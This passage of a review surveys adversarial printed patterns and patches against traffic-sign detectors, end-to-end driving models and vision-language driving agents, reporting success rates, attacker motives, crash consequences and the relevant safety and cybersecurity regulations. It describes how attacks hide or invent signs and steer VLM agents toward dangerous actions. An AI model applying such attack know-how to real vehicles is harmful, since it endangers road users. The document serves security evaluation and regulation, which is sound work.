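| Zhao and colleagues on YOLO v3 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and colleagues on YOLO v5 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The product has an advantage over the average as a measure of hiding because it isn't inflated by distances where a detector can't find any stop sign and the frame-level rate is 100%. YOLO v2 had a high average miss rate for a plain sign in the roadside videos, but the system-level score would be zero because the detector never missed the sign at close range.

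The team concludes that the earlier attacks may not be properly called effective at the system level, even in a white-box setting. That conclusion is too strong for Zhao and colleagues' attack. A pattern that hides a stop sign on 45% of approaches would be very dangerous, and the true danger may be higher. The score is low mainly because of detections at 5 to 10 metres, which are too late for a car at 30 miles per hour to stop. The formula counts these as failed attacks because the sign would appear on the display, even though the car would still run it.

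For the 2023 simulation study, the group printed sign images supplied by Zhao and colleagues, and YOLO v3 missed them in only 10% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The rebuilt attack, with a miss rate of 99%, would probably have kept the tracker from picking up the sign before the braking point, which might have changed the simulation's result.

The estimated system-level rates were 11% to 14.5% on the six academic models that the team used to test transfer. RP2 scored 14.5% on these models but only 6.6% on its own detector, even though its frame-level rate was lower on the six models. This is probably because RP2 hid the sign from one or two models for most of the approach and barely affected the rest.

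Memory can also make improvements to creation attacks look less valuable. When the team added Zhao and colleagues' nested design to an RP2 creation pattern, the frame-level success rate rose from under 70% to over 80%, but the estimated system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

### Creation attacks on newer cars

If memory helps creation attacks, they should succeed more often on commercial cars than disappearance attacks did. Ma and colleagues tested this in 2025 by driving two cars from leading brands past prints of their generated pictures. The false signs were a 5 km/h speed limit and a "Children Crossing" warning. They drove past each print ten times, moving the car away from the site after each run to clear its memory. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of runs.

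That is far above the 6.67% for hiding, and these were also transfer attacks. The difference can't be due to memory alone, because the patterns came from a newer method that also transferred much better between academic detectors. The study covers only two cars and two types of sign, neither a stop sign. It also reports no runs past an ordinary picture of the same size, which would have shown how readily these cars display signs that aren't there.

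In a driving simulator, Ma and colleagues compared their stop-sign pattern with Zhao and colleagues' poster and Sato and colleagues' generated images. The car stopped for the new pattern in all ten runs but never for the older ones. It detected the older patterns only at short range, too late for the planner to act on them.

These zeros show a weakness in the creation formula, which the commercial-car study had used to estimate a system-level success rate for Zhao and colleagues' poster of 87.6% in a white-box setting and 64.2% in transfer. Those figures may be reasonable for a display, where a detection just before the car passes the sign still counts. They are of little use for predicting braking, because an attacker then needs early detections. The zeros are also some evidence against the fear that a stop sign suddenly detected at close range will make a car brake abruptly, though they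 come from a single simulated system.

### Driving models without a separate sign detector

Some newer systems use an end-to-end driving model, which turns camera images directly into a planned path or a driving command, so they have no separate sign detector to fool. Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, attacked three such systems in the CARLA simulator. They had full access to each system's neural network but left the rest of its software unchanged. With a patch on the road, they made all three cars stop for no reason. In the case they describe most fully, a patch of random noise did not stop the car, so the effect came from the pattern rather than the presence of an object.

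Steering the cars off course was much harder. Patches changed the path that the network predicted in two systems, TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. If the predicted path points too far from the next GPS target, both systems ignore it and steer towards the target. When Wong and colleagues turned this rule off, the attack on TCP worked, but NEAT still drove correctly, probably because of the controller that converts its path into steering. The researchers calculate that the GPS rule alone makes a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town. They also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, which made the attacks easier than they would be with real prints.

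A single patch is also less effective when it has to work in many places. *Off the Rails* (2026) reports that one patch used across many recorded drives led to simulated collisions in 13.6% of cases, compared with 38.4% when the attacker could change the image pixels directly.

Other new systems use vision-language models, which describe the scene in words and recommend an action. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models in CARLA with patches on a bus shelter and a billboard, computing each patch only from a model's answers to about 6,000 queries. The models recommended the attacker's chosen action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames. Without a patch, they made inappropriate recommendations in 3.8% to 6.3% of frames. One model, Dolphins,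 mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of its descriptions without the patch and in 21% with it.

Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second and found that the errors lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row on average, long enough to defeat a vote over three to five frames. The longest runs are hard to reconcile with the patches' range, which the paper puts at about 30 metres. They came from a motorway scene at 85 km/h, and a car at that speed covers 30 metres in 1.3 seconds, or about three sampled frames. The success rates count recommendations, not crashes, and the researchers leave tests with real displays on a closed course to future work. *PhysPatch* (2025) is even less representative of a moving car, since it attacked its models on only the first frame of each of 1,000 driving scenes.

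## The threat to road safety and what safety rules require

Printed patterns endanger road users only if someone has a reason to use them. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued that an attacker has much easier ways to make cars miss a stop sign.

### Why not just remove the sign?

An attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction needs them not to stop, and it doesn't matter whether a detector has made a mistake. The attacker can also change the sign and its surroundings in any way. Gilmer and colleagues point out that Evtimov and colleagues' stickers took a lot of effort and expertise compared with putting a bag over the sign, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it over. Knocking the sign over works against every detector, in any light and from any angle, and signs already fall over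 without an attacker.

Designers of self-driving cars have to deal with missing signs even without attacks, because signs blow over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and detectors miss some ordinary signs. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted the value of a detector that resists small adversarial changes but does worse on unaltered signs. Suppose attackers have altered one stop sign in 100,000, and a defence cuts the miss rate on altered signs from 80% to 10%. That prevents 0.7 misses per 100,000 signs. If the defence also raises the miss rate on ordinary signs by a tenth of a percentage point, it adds about 100 misses. But the adversarial training that Hingun and colleagues tested did little or no harm to the detection of ordinary signs.

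Much of the paper criticises defences against changes too small to see, and that criticism has little bearing on bold printed patterns. The comparison with a bag does apply to these patterns, and there are three main replies to it.

An adversarial print may look harmless. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack is easier to deny and may last longer before anyone detects it. Eykholt and colleagues designed their stickers to resemble graffiti, a common form of vandalism, whereas drivers would probably report a bagged sign. But the stop-sign studies did not measure how long an altered sign stays up, and a road authority may clean off graffiti too. Disguise also limits the attack, because small stickers work much less well than large ones. Ordinary-looking damage might be a better disguise. *SeoulTech develops AI framework to assess vision-system robustness* (Awan, 2026) describes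 software that generates realistic wear on traffic signs and shows how this wear can mislead recognition systems. If real wear can also mislead them, carmakers have to solve the problem even if nobody attacks a sign.

Another reply is that once someone has published a working pattern, other people can print it without expertise, which weakens the point about effort. But they still have to visit every sign, as they would with a bag, and the pattern may work on only one model of car. Sales figures in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* give a rough limit on its reach. The best-selling brand accounted for about 15% of the cars that the 15 leading brands sold in the United States in 2023. A pattern that fooled every car of that brand and no others would leave the other 85% unaffected, while a bag hides the sign from all of them.

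The third reply, that a print can also invent a sign, is the most convincing, because removing signs can't make a car stop where there is no sign. Creation attacks also seem more practical than hiding attacks, since the commercial cars that Ma and colleagues tested displayed false signs in nearly every run. Here too, it would be simpler to put up a copy of a real sign. Gilmer and colleagues found many shops selling T-shirts with road signs on them. An adversarial print is better than a copy only if people must not recognise it as a sign.

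Gilmer and colleagues' argument therefore holds for an attacker who wants to hide one sign from as many cars as possible, but it is weaker for one who wants only automated cars to fail while human drivers notice nothing, for example to damage a carmaker's reputation.

### The consequences of a missed sign and an invented one

The danger depends on what the car does with a detection and whether a person can correct it.

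| System | Missed stop sign | Invented stop sign |
|---|---|---|
| Driver-assistance display | No icon appears, but the driver can still see the sign | A false icon or warning appears, which the driver can ignore |
| Car that brakes by itself, with a driver | The car drives on unless the driver brakes in time | The car brakes for no reason, and the car behind may hit it |
| Driverless taxi | The car may enter the junction unless a map or another sensor prevents it | The car stops, perhaps repeatedly, with nobody at the wheel to override it |

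A display is the least dangerous case because the driver controls the car. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) requires new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts drivers when they exceed the limit. The system may get the limit from road signs, map data, infrastructure signals or a combination of these. A false speed-limit sign could cause a wrong warning, but the driver must be able to exceed the prompted speed and switch the system off. A missed sign matters more if the driver relies on the display. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* notes that 25 mph signs usually stand in residential or school areas, where children may be crossing.

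When the car brakes by itself, the driver has to notice an error quickly. At 30 miles per hour, a car that brakes gently has to begin about 26 metres before the stop line. If the driver waits until that point to see whether the car will brake and then takes one second to react, the car travels another 13 metres. Less than 13 metres then remain, and even hard braking takes 15. An attentive driver can prevent the violation only by acting before it is clear that the car has missed the sign.

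An invented sign shifts much of the danger to the car behind. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 miles per hour, 10 metres apart, when the first brakes hard at 6 metres per second squared. The second driver reacts after one second and brakes equally hard. By then the gap has shrunk by 3 metres, and the first car is 6 metres per second slower than the second. The second car closes the remaining 7 metres in about 1.2 seconds and hits the first at a relative speed of about 13 miles per hour. A collision at that speed on an open road would usually be less serious than a side-on crash at a junction, but it could be much worse on a motorway.

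A driverless taxi has no driver to correct either error. Repeated false stops could also block a road, which makes the denial-of-service attack that Eykholt and colleagues suggested more plausible for taxis than for private cars. The commercial-car studies tested displays in cars with drivers, so their success rates are not estimates for taxis.

### What maps, other sensors and drivers change

A map can protect against either missed signs or false ones, depending on how the car combines it with the camera. Suppose the map contains 98% of stop signs, and a pattern hides a sign from the camera on 20% of approaches. If the car stops whenever either source reports a sign, it misses a real sign only when both fail, which happens on 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.4% of approaches. This assumes that the attacker chooses signs at random. An attacker who knew which signs were missing from the map would cause a miss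 much more often. The car would also stop for a printed false sign. If it stops only when both sources report a sign, it ignores most false signs, but it misses a real one on 1 − 0.98 × 0.8, or about 22%, of approaches. It would also ignore every temporary sign missing from the map.

Radar and lidar can't read a printed sign, but they can detect a lorry crossing the junction. They could therefore prevent some crashes that follow a missed sign, if the other vehicle is visible early enough. They do little against an invented stop sign, because an empty road does not prove that the sign is false.

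Most printed hiding attacks leave the sign recognisable to people, so a driver who is watching the road can still stop. A bag over the sign or a fallen sign removes the warning for both the car and the driver. For supervised cars, covering or knocking down the sign is therefore both easier and more dangerous than a printed attack. This difference in danger disappears in a driverless taxi, which has no driver to see the sign.

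### Malicious use on public roads

The studies of printed attacks from 2017 to 2026 describe only researchers' own tests. None documents a malicious use against cars on a public road, though someone may have tried it.

Official records might not reveal an attack. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that the US road safety agency NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. That rule would not cover a missed sign that causes no crash. The European Union requires new cars to record data such as speed, braking and the state of their safety systems around the time of a collision. The list of required data includes "relevant input parameters" of those systems but does not specifically mention camera images. Investigators might therefore have to examine the sign itself, but an attacker could have removed the print by then.

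### Cybersecurity and safety standards

NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access, and by the stage of the model's life cycle. A printed stop-sign pattern is an evasion attack, because it changes the input to a trained model. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no threshold that cars must meet. Manufacturers can still use its terms to make their claims more precise, since resistance to transfer attacks is a much weaker claim than resistance to white-box attacks.

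UN Regulation 155 is binding where countries apply it. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) explains that manufacturers must show they have a system for managing cybersecurity risks during development, during production and after production. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide by the vehicle security company VicOne, the regulation has covered all new vehicles in the EU since 7 July 2024 and new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

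UN R155, as published by the European Union (2025), defines a threat as "a potential cause of an unwanted incident" that may result in harm, which is broad enough to include a printed sign. However, the regulation's own list of threats concentrates on other things. VicOne's *What is UN R155?* counts 69 attack vectors or risks in that list, with examples such as back-end servers, messages inside the car and software updates. A manufacturer could reasonably include printed signs in its risk assessment, but the regulation sets no maximum success rate for attacks that use them.

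Many manufacturers use the standard ISO/SAE 21434 for that assessment. It combines ratings of how feasible an attack is and how much harm it would do. A manufacturer might rate the feasibility of a hiding attack as low because few patterns transfer to commercial cars. If someone then published a pattern that worked on its model, the feasibility rating should rise, even though the car had not changed.

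Other standards apply when a sign goes undetected for reasons other than an attack. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes ISO 26262 as the standard for functional safety, which covers hazards from faults such as a broken camera. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF, covers performance limits and foreseeable misuse, so it would apply to a worn or dirty sign. A sticker that an attacker designed to look like dirt falls under the cybersecurity standard, although the car's error and the remedy may be the same as for real dirt. Gilmer and colleagues' comparison is a good reason to analyse these cases together.

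ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, adds guidance on the safety requirements for AI components, their training data and the evidence that they are safe enough. Like the other ISO documents, it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026), a study of perception in self-driving cars, cites it alongside ISO/SAE 21434.

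### How far the EU AI Act applies to cars

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (European Commission, *Article 15*). Where appropriate, their developers must take measures against adversarial examples, described as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans, which for a car could include a map or a second sensor, but it sets no numerical limits.

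But Article 15 does not apply directly to cars. The Act divides product laws into two groups, and those on vehicle approval are in Section B of Annex I. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act, states that only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Section B. Three more articles can apply, but only once the vehicle rules incorporate the Act's requirements.

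Article 15 applies to cars indirectly. The AI Act amended Regulation 2019/2144 so that the European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when it writes technical rules for automated vehicles. The amendment covers AI used as a safety component in fully automated vehicles and in those that can drive for some periods without continuous supervision, so it does not cover a sign display in an ordinary car. Driverless taxis are still tested in detail through vehicle approval. A regulation that the European Union (2026) adopted in March provides for approval authorities or their technical services to assess the driving system against its own technical specifications.

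| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended Act enters into force, and Articles 102 to 110, which change other product laws, apply |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application of the AI Act |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the separate uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products under Annex I |

Under the amended text, Article 15 is not among the articles that apply to Section B products, so a vehicle component can count as high-risk under Article 6(1) without having to meet Article 15 directly. ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, a summary for the transport industry, gives vehicle safety components as an example of systems that face high-risk obligations from August 2028, but the amended text doesn't support this.

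Detailed standards are also scarce. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists one published harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The others were still in development, so carmakers could not yet use a harmonised standard to decide what level of robustness is "appropriate".

### Evidence that a camera system tolerates printed attacks

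A manufacturer would first need to specify which signs, speeds, weather and kinds of attacker its safety claim covers, and what the car must do. A track test can check whether the car stops before the line at up to 35 miles per hour, while a 95% detection rate on altered signs is little evidence that the car is safe.

The manufacturer should then attack its own detector with full access, which outside researchers usually lack. If a supplier made the camera system, the supplier would have to provide that access or run the tests itself. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, from the UK approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, explains that manufacturers must identify risks from their suppliers and pass security requirements on to them.

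A failed attack is evidence that a detector is robust only if the attack was strong. Gilmer and colleagues cite work showing that 18 proposed defences were less robust than their designers had reported. They recommend checking for "hardness inversion", in which a system seems to resist a stronger attacker better than a weaker one. The trained Faster R-CNN in the benchmark by Hingun and colleagues showed a slight inversion. A manufacturer with such a result would need to improve the attack before trusting the defence. Certified defences avoid this problem, but only for small patches.

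Each test also needs enough runs. If a car passes n independent runs without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with the result at the usual 95% level is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After three successful runs, the failure rate p could still be as high as 63%, and after 30 it could still be about 10%. To show a failure rate below 1%, the car has to pass about 300 runs without a failure. Repeating a run with the same print in the same light adds less evidence than the formula assumes, so the runs should use different prints, places and weather. Simulation can help find the worst conditions, which the track tests then need to include.

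The same programme should include plain signs, missing signs, signs covered by bags, harmless posters and printed false signs. Plain signs and harmless posters are the controls, while missing signs test the safeguard that Gilmer and colleagues consider necessary regardless. The manufacturer would also have to report unnecessary braking, since a car that stops for anything red and octagonal would do very well in a test of hidden signs but would also brake when it shouldn't. A software update that changes the detector makes the old results unreliable, because a pattern that failed against the previous version might work against the new one.
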